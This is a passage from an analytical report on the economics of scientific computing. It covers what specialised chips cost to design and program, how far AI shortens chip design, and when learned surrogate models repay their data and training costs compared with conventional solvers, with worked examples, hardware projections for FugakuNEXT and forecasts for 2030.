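A new chip also needs new software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program costs about 11 dollars a line, assuming a programmer costs 55 dollars an hour and writes five lines in that time. Rewriting 100,000 lines would add about 1.1 million dollars to the development cost. That is less than 4 per cent of the cost of a 30-million-dollar design, but a quarter of the cost of the 28-nanometre design. Rewriting a million lines would cost 11 million dollars, more than designing either of the cheaper chips.

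Once a group has paid to move its code to a specialised chip, it would also have to pay to move back, so general chips need a larger advantage to justify the switch.

The figure of 11 dollars predates AI models that write code, and is probably too high now. But someone still has to check the converted code for bugs that automatic tests miss, as in the RIKEN experiment, and a new chip would have few existing programs for a model to learn from. Chip designers can plan for this. OpenAI says it designed its Jalapeño chip so that AI could program it.

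### Whether AI makes chip design cheaper

OpenAI says that it and the chip company Broadcom took the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. It believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and get about 16 months, which they still call extremely fast. The nine months therefore exclude some of the preparation, as well as the time to manufacture and test the chip. An earlier TechSpot report described a team of 40 people working with Broadcom.

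AI seems to deserve a modest share of the credit. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises an interview with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the model searched for better settings for components that engineers had already optimised. This made parts of the chip significantly smaller and took weeks off the schedule. If general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, finishing four weeks earlier preserves about 3 per cent of a specialised chip's lead.

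Other companies are also adopting these tools. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is working with Cadence and Synopsys, the main suppliers of chip-design software, but that bringing a chip to market can still take years. The benefits NVIDIA described were shorter verification runs and the chance to compare more designs. These could lead to better chips without making them cheaper to develop.

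Mask costs limit how much AI could save on the cheap designs that a scientific group might afford. Masks make up two thirds of the cost of the 16-nanometre deep-learning chip, and a better design tool doesn't change what the factory charges for them. If AI halved every other cost, the total would fall by 17 per cent, from 8.6 to about 7.2 million dollars. At 40 nanometres, where masks are cheaper, it would fall by 31 per cent.

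AI could save a larger share of the development cost on the most advanced chips, because software and verification make up almost two thirds of the IBS estimate. Halving both would cut the estimate from 725 million dollars to about 490 million. A group with a tenfold speedup would then still need to replace about 560 million dollars' worth of general chips to break even.

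## How many runs a learned model needs to repay its cost

A learned model usually costs far less to develop than a chip, but it has to repay its cost in the same way, with a saving on every run. Let D be the cost of generating the training data, R the cost of training, c the cost of one conventional run and m the cost of one run with the learned model. The break-even number, N, is

$$N = \frac{D + R}{c - m}$$

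All four costs have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours on one machine. If m is at least as large as c, no number of runs repays the model's cost.

The training data often come from the solver that the model will replace. If they take n full conventional runs, then D = nc, and dividing everything by c gives

$$N = \frac{n + R/c}{1 - m/c}$$

The number of runs needed to break even, N, is at least the number of training simulations, n, even if the model costs nothing else to train or run. A group that needs 500 simulations can't save money with a model that takes 500 simulations to train. If the model cuts the cost of a run by a fifth, N is at least 5n. Developers of learned weather models avoid most of the cost of generating training data, because ECMWF had already produced the ERA5 data for other purposes.

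### A gas-flow program with all four costs

*Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (Roohi, 2026) gives all four costs for a program that simulates thin gases, where molecules travel so far between collisions that the usual fluid equations fail. The program follows millions of particles and adjusts their velocities at every step, using a formula with nine coefficients for each cell of the grid. It finds the coefficients by computing detailed statistics of the particles' velocities and then solving nine linear equations. Roohi trained a small neural network, with about 204,000 parameters, to estimate the coefficients from 16 simpler quantities, such as density and temperature. The rest of the program stayed the same, and both versions ran on GPUs.

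The main test simulates gas in a square box with a sliding lid.

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating the training data, D | 2,016.60 |
| Training, R | 1,155.61 |
| One conventional run, c | 664.65 |
| One run with the network, m | 543.29 |

$$N = \frac{2016.60 + 1155.61}{664.65 - 543.29} = \frac{3172.21}{121.36} \approx 26.1$$

By the 27th run, the network has therefore saved as much time as its training and training data took. If the training data took no time, it would reach that point by the tenth run. Further savings are modest because the program runs only 1.22 times as fast. A group that did 100 runs would save about 2.5 hours out of 18.5.

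The gain is small because the network replaces only one part of the calculation. In a test that took the conventional program about 100 seconds, finding the coefficients took 26 seconds, and the rest was work that both versions have to do. The network took 8 seconds to find them. Even a network that ran instantly would need about 18 runs to repay its cost.

The true break-even number may be higher than 26. The training data came from five simulations of 35,000 steps each. At the speed in the breakdown, those would take about 5,800 seconds, nearly three times the listed time, which would raise the break-even number to about 57. The training simulations may have used fewer particles or a faster GPU, which would explain the gap. Each extra training run used to experiment with the network's design also adds 9.5 to the break-even number.

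In a second test, of gas flowing past a cylinder at ten times the speed of sound, the network made the program 3.9 times as fast. Roohi estimates a higher break-even number, about 55 runs, because these runs are short, so each saves only 58 seconds. The estimate assumes that producing the data and training the network take as long as they did for the box. It also assumes that the network would work for other flows, since there is no need to repeat a finished simulation. Roohi didn't test this, as the cylinder network was trained and tested on the same flow.

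For the box, Roohi tested new conditions, with a faster lid and a gas up to about seven times as thin as in the training data. Errors in speed and temperature stayed below 0.3 per cent. Errors in a measure of heat flow were larger, at 3.7 per cent for the less thin of the two gases tested and 7.2 per cent for the thinner one. A network trained only on flows that vary in one direction did not adequately reproduce the temperatures in the two-dimensional box. The 26 runs therefore have to be fairly similar to the training simulations.

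### The solver in the comparison has to be a good one

The formula divides by the difference between c and m, so a small error in c can change the break-even number a lot. If a programmer sped up the part of the gas-flow program that the network replaces, so that a conventional run took 10 per cent less time, the break-even number would more than double. If the run took 18 per cent less time, the network would save nothing.

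c should be measured using the best available solver, at the same accuracy as the learned model and on comparable hardware. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, turned the first two requirements into rules for judging published comparisons. Their accuracy rule requires the two methods to have either equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often break it by timing a learned model against the highly accurate solver that produced its training data. A solver runs faster on a coarser grid, so a learned model that is only as accurate as the coarse-grid run should be compared with that run. Without this rule, simply coarsening a solver's grid could count as a large speedup. Their efficiency rule requires the conventional method to be efficient for the equations being solved.

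McGreivy and Hakim searched for articles that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields, and that compare its speed with a standard solver's. They excluded one popular method, physics-informed neural networks, because researchers already know that it is slower than standard solvers for this purpose. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, 4 reported doing worse and 2 reported similar or mixed results. They judged the 76 positive claims as follows:

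| Comparison | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver, or unequal accuracy | 60 | 79% |
| Doubtful | 2 | 3% |
| Fair | 14 | 18% |

In their article-by-article list, just over 40 articles broke the accuracy rule and 25 broke the efficiency rule, with some breaking both. Of the 14 fair comparisons, only three state a plain speedup, and these range from 2 to 5 times. Many of the other articles report speedups of hundreds or thousands of times.

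McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons in ten articles, most of them highly cited, using better solvers. The better solver was at least 100 times as fast as the original in nine cases and beat the learned model in seven. It didn't beat the model in the most cited article in the review, which claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times over a solver on a 64-by-64 grid. The better solver there used a different method on a 7-by-7 grid and was at least 100 times as fast as the original, so the learned model's advantage is at most about tenfold.

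A correction of that size also changes the break-even number. Suppose a model needs 1,000 solver runs for its training data, takes as much computing to train as another 100 runs, and is 1,000 times as fast as the solver. Its break-even number is about 1,100. If an equally accurate solver is 100 times as fast as the first and also generates the training data, training takes as much computing as 10,000 runs of the new solver. The model is only ten times as fast as that solver, and the break-even number rises to about 12,200.

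The review's verdicts are the judgement of two people, although they counted an article as passing a rule when they were unsure. The ten repeated comparisons mostly involve simple one- and two-dimensional problems, for which good solvers need very little computation, so learned models may do better on harder ones. The review also argues that researchers seldom publish negative results, which would bias the literature further towards learned models.

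In the commentary *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, Brandstetter (2024) accepts that the analysis revealed problems with fair comparison and asks for stronger benchmark problems, but still calls learned solvers a promising direction. Brandstetter had something to lose by agreeing, as the lead author of one of the 60 articles with an unfair comparison.

### A GPU network against a CPU simulator

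Comparable hardware is the hardest of the three requirements to meet when the conventional program runs only on CPUs. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate Finesse, the standard simulator for these detectors. A detector design consists of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, whose settings are adjusted to make the detector as sensitive as possible. They used the network to generate designs, checked them with Finesse, and used the checked designs as new training data for the next round.

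This table gives the time each approach took to reach a set level of sensitivity. The network's times include generating its data and training it.

| Adjustable settings | Finesse alone | With the network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 1.3 |
| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 3.3 |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 9.5 |

On these figures, the network recovers the time spent creating it within a single search. Both approaches used 256 CPU cores, but the network could also use up to 11 GPU nodes. The times don't reflect this extra hardware, so a comparison in money would be less favourable to the network.

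Finesse can't directly calculate how the sensitivity responds to each setting, so the conventional search changes the settings one at a time and simulates the detector again after each change. For the largest design, one improvement takes 170 simulations of about 1.2 seconds each, or more than three minutes. The network gives all those responses at once, and a GPU improves 20,000 designs in less than 0.3 seconds.

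A simulator rewritten to use automatic differentiation could do the same without a network. This technique usually finds the response to every setting in a few times the computing time of one simulation. If it took as long as five simulations, each improvement to the largest design would be 34 times cheaper on the same CPUs, compared with 9.5 times cheaper using the network. The results therefore show that the network is cheaper than Finesse, the simulator these physicists have, but not that it is cheaper than one rewritten this way. The network is still useful to them, since rewriting Finesse would take a lot of work.

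The network didn't always find the better design, even when compared with the existing simulator, Finesse. After five days, Finesse alone had found a 29-setting detector almost five times as sensitive as the network's best. For the largest design, the network's best was about 200 times as sensitive as Finesse's.

*Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) describes another network trained to imitate Finesse, and reports that a full design search fell short of the expected 800-fold speedup because the program had to convert each Finesse model into a format the network could use. The researchers had put little effort into making the conversion faster, so the loss may be avoidable, but until then the conversion time counts as part of m.

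### A fast solver on a gaming card

*An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization* (Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro, 2026) describes TOF3D, a conventional program that would be hard for any learned model to beat. Topology optimisation decides where to put material in a part to make it, for example, as stiff as possible for its weight. TOF3D divides the part into small blocks, calculates how it bends under load, moves material to where it helps most, and repeats this 300 times. It uses multigrid to speed up the bending calculations, which involve millions of equations.

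The program runs on an RTX 3060, a gaming GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. Optimising each of eight designs with 4.2 to 5.2 million blocks took 9 to 35 minutes, and designs with 33.5 million blocks took 78 to 309 minutes. The program works almost entirely in FP32, which gaming cards handle much faster than FP64. Using FP64 instead changed the calculated properties of the finished designs by at most 0.0013 per cent.

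On the same card, another open GPU program took 21 seconds for a round that TOF3D finished in 1.8. The slower program does part of its work in FP64, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed on a data-centre GPU. But on the gaming card, a learned model's speedup would be almost 12 times as high when measured against the slower program as against TOF3D.

Pedrini and colleagues cite Ole Sigmund's 2022 proposal that papers on learned models should report a "fair break-even threshold", which would weigh the number of optimisations needed for training against the range of problems the model can handle. Pedrini and colleagues expect this threshold to be high, but they didn't test a learned model. If a model needed 10,000 training designs at 20 minutes each, generating them would take a single card 139 days. The model wouldn't save any computing time overall until it had produced at least 10,000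 useful designs. An engineering firm that optimises a few hundred parts a year would do better to run TOF3D.

### A routine that no network could profitably replace

Given enough runs, even a slow or expensive learned model would eventually save more than it took to build, but only if each run saved something. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) found no such saving in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, a study of exploding stars. Their program simulates the collapse of a massive star's core, and one routine calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in every cell at every step. This routine seemed an excellent candidate for replacement by a learned model because it took more computation per call than any other physics routine, it handled each cell separately, and the program could supply millions of exact training examples.

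However, the routine takes only 16.9 per cent of the running time on the slowest processor, so by Amdahl's law even a replacement that took no time would make the program only 1.2 times as fast. Thümmler and Kuroda had once expected up to 2.7 times, because they had assumed that since each call was slow, the routine took up a large share of the total running time. They then tried a network that was 5.8 times as fast per call. By the same law, the program should have run 1.16 times as fast, but the difference between the two versions was within measurement noise. One reason is that when the slowest processor has less to do, the step has to wait for another one.

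Stability was a bigger problem than speed. One network predicted a key quantity very accurately on held-out data but crashed the simulation within two steps. After many improvements, simulations using a larger network ran for a median of 1,086 steps before failing, across five training runs, but simulating the collapse takes 53,203 steps. The network's errors tended to be in the same direction, so they added up. Each step also starts from the result of the last, so the simulated star drifted into states unlike any in the training data, where the network was even less accurate. More examples from real simulations didn't help, because no real simulation passes through those states.

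The larger network's speed depended heavily on the code that ran it. Written in simple loops, it took seven times as long per call as the exact routine. With an optimised mathematics library, it took less time than the routine, and the whole program ran at about its original speed. The two versions of the code agreed to about 15 digits on each call, yet the simulation using one version passed 2,000 steps and the simulation using the other crashed at step 293.

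A common remedy is a safety check that sends unfamiliar cells back to the exact solver. Thümmler and Kuroda worked out when this pays. Let d be the fraction of cells sent back, and let r and g be the costs of the network and the check, each divided by the cost of the exact routine. The average cost per cell, compared with the exact routine, is

$$g + d + (1-d)\,r$$

which is less than 1 only if

$$d < \frac{1-g-r}{1-r}$$

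In their program r was 0.17 and g was 0.39, so to save time the check had to send back fewer than 53 per cent of cells. It sent back 96.8 per cent, so the exchange calculation took 36 per cent longer than before and the whole program ran at 94 to 96 per cent of its original speed. Better networks didn't solve this. Of two others compared, one lasted four times as long, but the check still sent back 98.1 per cent of its cells, against 99.7 per cent for the other. Thümmler and Kuroda estimate that even a check that took no time would make the program only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent faster.

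The check prevented crashes, but the results were still wrong. In one run the exact solver handled 99.88 per cent of cells, and the network handled the other one in 800 or so. After 6,000 steps the density at the centre of the star was 19.9 per cent too low, and the error was growing steadily.

Thümmler and Kuroda suggest speeding up the exact routine instead, and cite another group that reported a speedup of up to 100 on a GPU. That figure is relative to a single CPU core, so it doesn't meet the requirement for comparable hardware. The 1.2-fold ceiling would also apply if only this routine ran faster. Sharing the work more evenly between processors might help more. Thümmler and Kuroda estimate this would make the program 1.13 to 1.40 times as fast, without a learned model. All their timings come from one program and one model star, on CPUs only.

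### When a learned model is likely to pay

How much a learned component can save depends mainly on the share of the running time taken by the work it replaces. The next table compares four programs. The shares for the gas flows come from Roohi's breakdowns and count only work that the network makes unnecessary. Thümmler and Kuroda cite the nuclear-burning program. Its developers measured only the speedup of the reactions, so the speedup of the whole program is inferred from the drop in the reactions' share of the running time, from 59.5 to 29.4 per cent.

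| Program | Share replaced | Highest possible speedup | Speedup of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos in a collapsing star | 17% | 1.2 | none |
| Thin gas in a box | 26% | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Nuclear burning in a star | 60% | 2.5 | about 1.7 |
| Thin gas past a cylinder | 81% | 5.4 | 3.9 |

Thümmler and Kuroda say they found no published case in which replacing a routine that takes a minority of the running time made a whole simulation measurably faster. Roohi had described one two months earlier, the gas in a box. But a model that replaces only a small share of the work needs more runs to make up for the computing spent on its data and training. If that takes as much computing time as 100 conventional runs, a model that saves 18 per cent of each run needs about 550 runs to break even, while one that replaces the whole solver and takes negligible time to run needs 100.

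Only runs that the model can handle count towards breaking even. A design team that varies one shape within a fixed range may have thousands of suitable runs. A research group that changes the equations or the geometry for each project may have very few, and every retraining raises the number needed to break even.

The length of each run also matters, because a model that uses its outputs as its next inputs can build up more error over a longer run. A learned weather model takes 40 steps to make a ten-day forecast, then starts again from a state based on new observations. The neutrino network would have needed more than 50,000 steps without such a correction.

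A group can tolerate more error when someone checks the result. In the detector search, Finesse checks the designs that the network proposes, so a bad prediction wastes some computing time but doesn't lead anyone to build a bad detector. The same approach could work in topology optimisation, where checking a proposed part takes far fewer calculations than designing it. The computing time for these checks should be included in m. A long simulation of a star has no equally quick check, since the only way to find the 19.9 per cent error was to run the exact solver over the same period.

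Thümmler and Kuroda now recommend that, before training anything, a group measure how much of its program's running time the model would replace, and stop if the highest possible speedup is too small to justify the work. They admit that they worked in roughly the opposite order.

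## How faster hardware changes the point at which learned models pay

New chips usually make conventional solvers cheaper to run, and so make the training data they generate cheaper too. Learned models therefore do not necessarily gain a cost advantage over solvers every year, even though AI chips are improving fastest at the arithmetic that neural networks use.

### Hardware progress in the break-even formula

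Suppose new hardware runs conventional solvers k times as fast and neural networks j times as fast. If the training data come from the solver, D and c both fall by a factor of k, while the training cost, R, and the cost of a learned run, m, fall by a factor of j. Putting these into the break-even formula and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives

$$N = \frac{D + R/a}{c - m/a}, \qquad a = \frac{j}{k}$$

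where D, R, c and m are today's costs. Only the ratio a matters, which is how much more networks gain than solvers. If a new machine runs everything ten times as fast, a is 1 and the break-even number doesn't change.

If faster hardware speeds up neural networks more than the solver, the number of runs needed to break even, N, falls, but never below D/c, the limit set by generating the training data. If only the solver gets faster, N rises, and the learned model can no longer break even once the solver's speedup, k, reaches c/m, the learned model's present speed advantage.

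The gas-flow program from the last section needs 26 runs to break even and has a speedup of only 1.22, so small changes matter. The figures below are this report's own calculations, made by applying the formula to Roohi's timings.

| Change | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| None, or everything faster by the same factor | 26 |
| Conventional run 1.1 times as fast | 49 |
| Conventional run 1.2 times as fast | 268 |
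| Conventional run 1.23 times as fast | never |
| Training and learned run twice as fast | 7 |

The estimate of 7 is optimistic, because most of the learned run is still conventional code. In Roohi's breakdown, the network takes only 9.6 per cent of the learned run's time. If training and the network both ran twice as fast, the break-even number would be 18. If both took no time, it would be 12, so the lower limit is 12 rather than the 3 given by D/c.

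A chip that ran all conventional code 1.1 times as fast would also speed up most of the learned run, because the two versions share that code, so the break-even number would rise only to 28. At a factor of 3.3, the conventional routine would be as fast as the network that replaces it, and the learned version would never break even. The 49 and the "never" in the table therefore apply when only this routine gets faster, which is more likely to result from better code than from a new chip.

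The formula also assumes constant prices. In practice, a group pays for data and training first and collects the savings later, when computing is cheaper and each run saves less money. If speed per dollar grows by 49 per cent a year for both solvers and networks, the saving per run shrinks by a third every year. A group that did ten gas-flow runs a year would then break even at the end of the fifth year, after almost 50 runs, and a group that did eight a year would never break even. If the first group kept its budget constant and did more runs as prices fell, it would break even in the third year. Equal progress can therefore help or hurt a group, depending on whether it does more runs as prices fall.

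### FugakuNEXT as a case of unequal progress

RIKEN plans to start operating FugakuNEXT, Fugaku's successor, in about 2030. The targets in this table come from two sets of slides by RIKEN researchers, *Reducing Numerical Precision Requirements in HPC Applications* (Dawson, Ozaki and colleagues) and *The Convergence of HPC, AI, and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025).

| | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT target | Gain |
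|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (10¹⁸ operations/s) | 0.54 | 2.6 to 3.0 | 5 to 6 times |
| FP16 on matrix units (10¹⁸ operations/s) | 2.15 | over 150 | over 70 times |
| Memory bandwidth (10¹⁵ bytes/s) | 163 | over 800 | about 5 times |

At face value, these figures imply that networks would gain 12 to 14 times as much as solvers. Even that would only reduce the gas-flow program's break-even number from 26 to about 12, because producing the training data would still require as much computing relative to a conventional run.

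The real advantage will probably be much smaller, partly because the comparison starts from Fugaku, which has little low-precision hardware and whose users could already train networks on GPUs elsewhere. Between NVIDIA's H200 and Rubin, FP16 speed rose slightly less than memory bandwidth, so a is about 0.9 for a memory-bound solver and the break-even number would rise slightly. For a solver limited by FP64 speed, which hardly changed, a is about 4.

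Networks also rarely run at peak speed, as the learned force models showed, and some can't safely use 16-bit numbers. Li, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning*, train models that choose the output of each power station on a grid. They use 32-bit numbers (FP32) throughout because they judge a prediction partly by whether supply matches demand. Any mismatch is a small difference between large numbers, which rounding could distort.

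Solvers can use the low-precision hardware too. Dawson and colleagues expect memory-bound codes to gain less than 5-fold on FugakuNEXT if they keep their data in FP64, but 10- or 20-fold if they store it in shorter formats. In their tests on quantum chemistry codes, emulating FP64 with four to six slices seemed to be enough, which takes 10 to 21 low-precision multiplications instead of the 28 needed for the usual seven slices.

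Matsuoka describes an earthquake simulation by Ichimura, Fujita and colleagues, who rewrote its main calculation for 8-bit integer units. This made the whole program 3.4 times as fast on an A100, with the same accuracy as FP64. A change in how the program divides up the ground let it use larger blocks, which raised the total speedup to 17 times. A learned model 17 times as fast as the old program would therefore be no faster than the new one.

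Matsuoka aims for simulations on RIKEN's planned FugakuNEXT to run about 100 times as fast as on Fugaku. He expects a factor of 10 to 20 from hardware, 2 to 8 from mixed precision or emulation, and 10 to 25 from learned models. Conventional solvers would also benefit from most of the hardware and precision gains. The hardware factor is higher than the planned gains in FP64 speed and bandwidth, so it must include something else. These are all plans, and Dawson and colleagues warn that the ratios may change with the manufacturers' designs.

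If learned models are 10 to 25 times as fast as conventional solvers, better AI chips will add little to the saving per run. A model that is ten times as fast already saves 90 per cent of the solver's time on each run, so even an infinitely fast chip would reduce the number of runs needed to break even by only a tenth, apart from any saving on training.

### A fluid solver that relied on matrix units

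One learned solver shows how much of a speedup can come from hardware that favours networks. In *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics*, Kochkov, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulated two-dimensional turbulence. They kept most of a standard solver but replaced the formula that estimates the velocity between grid points. A small network chose the weights for each estimate from the nearby flow, so the solver could use a coarse grid without losing as much accuracy.

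On the same grid, the learned solver did 150 times as much arithmetic as the standard one. But on one core of a Google TPU, most of this ran on low-precision matrix units, and the network did 12.5 times as many operations per second as the standard solver. The learned solver was therefore only 12 times slower. It matched the accuracy of a grid ten times finer in each direction, which would also have needed time steps a tenth as long, so it had a thousandth as many updates to do:

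$$\frac{10 \times 10 \times 10}{150 / 12.5} \approx 80$$

If the TPU had run both kinds of arithmetic equally fast, the speedup would have been about 7. The group also tested a method that models the smallest eddies instead of resolving them. There the learned solver matched a grid eight times finer and was about 40 times as fast.

A better conventional algorithm later eliminated the learned solver's overall advantage. McGreivy and Hakim judged the standard solver inefficient for this problem and repeated the comparison with a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of smooth waves. This method was at least 100 times as fast as the original solver and beat the learned one, even though the learned solver still had its hardware advantage. In the formula, k now exceeded c/m.

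That result doesn't apply to every flow. Pseudo-spectral methods work best for smooth flows in a simple box, like the ones in these tests, and are much harder to use around a car or inside an engine. The learned solver's network also learned only local rules, so Kochkov and colleagues could train it on a small area and use it on a larger one without losing accuracy, an advantage that affects D.

### Why cheaper training may not help much

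For many learned models, the data cost far more than the training, so faster AI chips reduce the smaller of the two costs. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra (2025), in *Fluid Intelligence*, estimate the cost of a general model of fluid flow that engineers could use for many shapes. Each training simulation has 500 million cells, takes 200,000 time steps and costs about 52 dollars on rented GPUs. The last two columns of this table add break-even numbers to their estimates, on the assumption that running the finished model costs nothing. The last column is also based on the assumption that networks gain four times as much from new chips as solvers do.

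| Training simulations | Data | Training | Break-even number | With a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $10.3 million | $0.4 million | 208,000 | 202,000 |
| 1 million | $51.8 million | $35.5 million | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 2 million | $103.7 million | $295 million | 7.7 million | 3.4 million |

For the smallest model, a fourfold advantage for AI chips reduces the break-even number by only 3 per cent, because training already costs just a twenty-sixth as much as generating the data. Training takes almost ten times as many operations, but Ashton and colleagues assume that a GPU does 250 times as many operations per second in training, with BF16, as in the fluid solver, with FP32. Their comparison therefore already includes most of the benefit of hardware improving faster for AI than for solvers.

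Faster training matters much more for the largest model, because model size has to grow with the amount of data. These rough estimates probably understate the cost of training, because they assume that a GPU sustains 3,000 trillion operations per second, more than the B200's peak of 2,250 trillion for ordinary matrices. At 60 per cent of that peak, training would cost about 2.2 times as much, but data would still make up over 90 per cent of the smallest model's cost.

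Lowering the floor, D/c, requires training data that takes less compute to generate. Setinek, Paischer and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*, mixed accurate simulations with rougher ones that took less compute because they used coarser grids or stopped the solver early. The network was also given each simulation's accuracy level, so it could learn from the rough ones and still produce accurate results when that input was set to the highest level.

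Across 20 combinations of equations, networks and sources of error, mixing reduced the computing needed to generate data by an average factor of 3.1, and by 6.3 in the best case, for the same final accuracy. For air flowing past a wing section, it cut simulation time on a 64-core CPU from two days to 19 hours. At the average saving, a model that previously needed data from 1,000 solver runs would need the equivalent of about 320. The tests covered only steady problems of moderate size, and the advantage disappears when a group can run a very large number of accurate simulations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Scaling Laws of Neural Surrogates in CFD* (2025), an earlier study, also treats data generation as the usual bottleneck.

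Weather is different because ERA5 already exists, so D is zero and the break-even number has no floor. It falls in proportion to the energy used for training. Training ECMWF's learned ensemble takes about as much energy as 120 to 270 conventional 15-day forecasts with 9 km cells. If AI chips became four times as efficient relative to the machines that run the conventional model, it would take as much as 30 to 70 forecasts. In either case, the learned ensemble makes enough forecasts within two days to save the energy used to train it.

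### The price of more accuracy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed accuracy, but scientists often use faster hardware to get more accurate results. For a solver that moves a three-dimensional flow through time, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve too, so the simulation needs 16 times as much computation. For the weather models described earlier, the increase is only eightfold because they keep the same number of vertical levels. A memory-bound code that runs 19 per cent faster each year on new chips would need 16 years of these gains to halve the grid spacing once without increasing its run time.

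A learned model's error often follows a scaling law, falling as a power of the number of training examples and of the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If n is the number of examples and M the number of parameters, Ashton and colleagues use

$$\text{error} \sim \frac{1}{M^{0.24}} + \frac{1}{n^{0.43}}$$

with constants left out. They took the exponents from an existing model called Poseidon. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.43), or 5, times as many examples and 2^(1/0.24), or 18, times as many parameters. A larger model also costs more to run. And if the aim is to get closer to the real flow, each training simulation has to be more accurate as well.

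Ashton and colleagues assume that the solver's error falls in proportion to its grid spacing. On that assumption, halving the error raises the four costs roughly as follows:

| Cost | Increase for half the error |
|---|---|
| One conventional run, c | 16 times |
| Training data, D | 80 times |
| Training, R | 90 times |
| One learned run, m | 18 times |

Each time the required error halves, the computation for data and training rises 5 to 6-fold relative to that for a conventional run, while the learned model's speedup hardly changes. The break-even number therefore rises at least fivefold, even if hardware speeds up solvers and networks equally. The learned model compares worse with a more sophisticated solver, whose error falls with the square of the grid spacing, because halving the error then takes only four times as much computation for a conventional run but still 90 times as much for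 training.

These results depend on the exponents, which vary a lot between problems. Li and colleagues trained 30 combinations of model size and data for each of two training goals on one power grid. *Transolver-$\sigma$* (2026) tests a network on flow through porous material, where increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the error by 19.7 per cent. The exponent in the last row of this table comes from those two points.

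| Learned model | Data exponent | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (Poseidon) | 0.43 | 5 times |
| Power grid, prediction error only | 0.60 | 3 times |
| Power grid, prediction error plus broken physical limits | 0.29 | 11 times |
| Flow through porous material | 0.14 | about 160 times |

The porous-flow network's error was only 0.4 per cent to begin with, so it may have been close to its limit. The contrast between the two power-grid rows matters more in practice, because a plan that overloads a line is of little use even if it is close to the best plan on average. Adding the physical limits to the training goal reduced violations 19-fold but made training take 2.4 times as long. The combined score also improved more slowly with extra data than prediction error alone did.

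Extending these curves is also risky. Li and colleagues varied the amount of data by a factor of 5 and describe their exponents as local to that range. Ashton and colleagues start from an error of 9 per cent with 80,000 examples and extrapolate to 3 per cent with about a million. If the true exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.43, the same improvement would take about 3 million examples.

### Three forecasts for 2030

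The effect of the next four years depends on which side improves more. This table applies the formula to the gas-flow network, which replaces part of a solver, and to the last section's hypothetical model, which replaces a whole solver. The hypothetical model needs 1,000 solver runs to generate its data and the equivalent of 100 more for training, and it is 1,000 times faster than the solver.

| What gains most by 2030 | Gas-flow network | Whole-solver model |
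|---|---|---|
| Nothing (today's figures) | 26 | 1,100 |
| AI chips: networks gain four times as much as solvers | 14 | 1,025 |
| Solver-specific machine: all conventional code runs ten times as fast | never | 2,020 |
| Solver algorithm: the replaced work takes half the time | 84 | 1,200 |

**If AI chips gain most**, learned models will become cheaper than conventional solvers sooner, but often not by much. The fourfold figure applies to solvers that depend on FP64 units and can't use emulation. The gap should be smaller for memory-bound solvers. If arithmetic speed and bandwidth return to their 2010–23 growth rates of 36 and 19 per cent a year, networks will gain 1.7 times as much as memory-bound solvers by 2030, and the gas-flow program will need 19 runs. The groups that benefit most will be those with free data, as in weather forecasting, and those whose models are so large that training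 costs more than the data.

**If solver-specific machines gain most**, learned components will no longer be worth using wherever such a machine is available, although a model that replaces a whole solver can still be worth using if its advantage shrinks tenfold. This seems the least likely of the three outcomes for most fields. NVIDIA's Rubin HPC, due in 2028, may help grid codes, but any extra bandwidth would speed up many networks too. A tenfold gain for the solver alone would probably require a machine like Anton, which few fields can afford.

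**If solver algorithms gain most**, the break-even number could jump at any time, without new hardware. The table assumes only a twofold gain. A hundredfold gain, like the one that overtook Kochkov and colleagues' solver, would raise the whole-solver model's break-even number about elevenfold, as in the last section's example. AI agents have made one kind of quantum chemistry calculation 6 to 17 times as fast, which would cancel the saving from many learned components. Solvers that experts have tuned for decades have less room for such gains.

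Of the three, better algorithms are the most likely to disrupt a particular group's plans by 2030, because the improvements can be large and AI has made them easier to look for. A group can reduce that risk by trying to speed up its solver before training a model. Any speedup will also reduce the computing time needed to generate training data with that solver.
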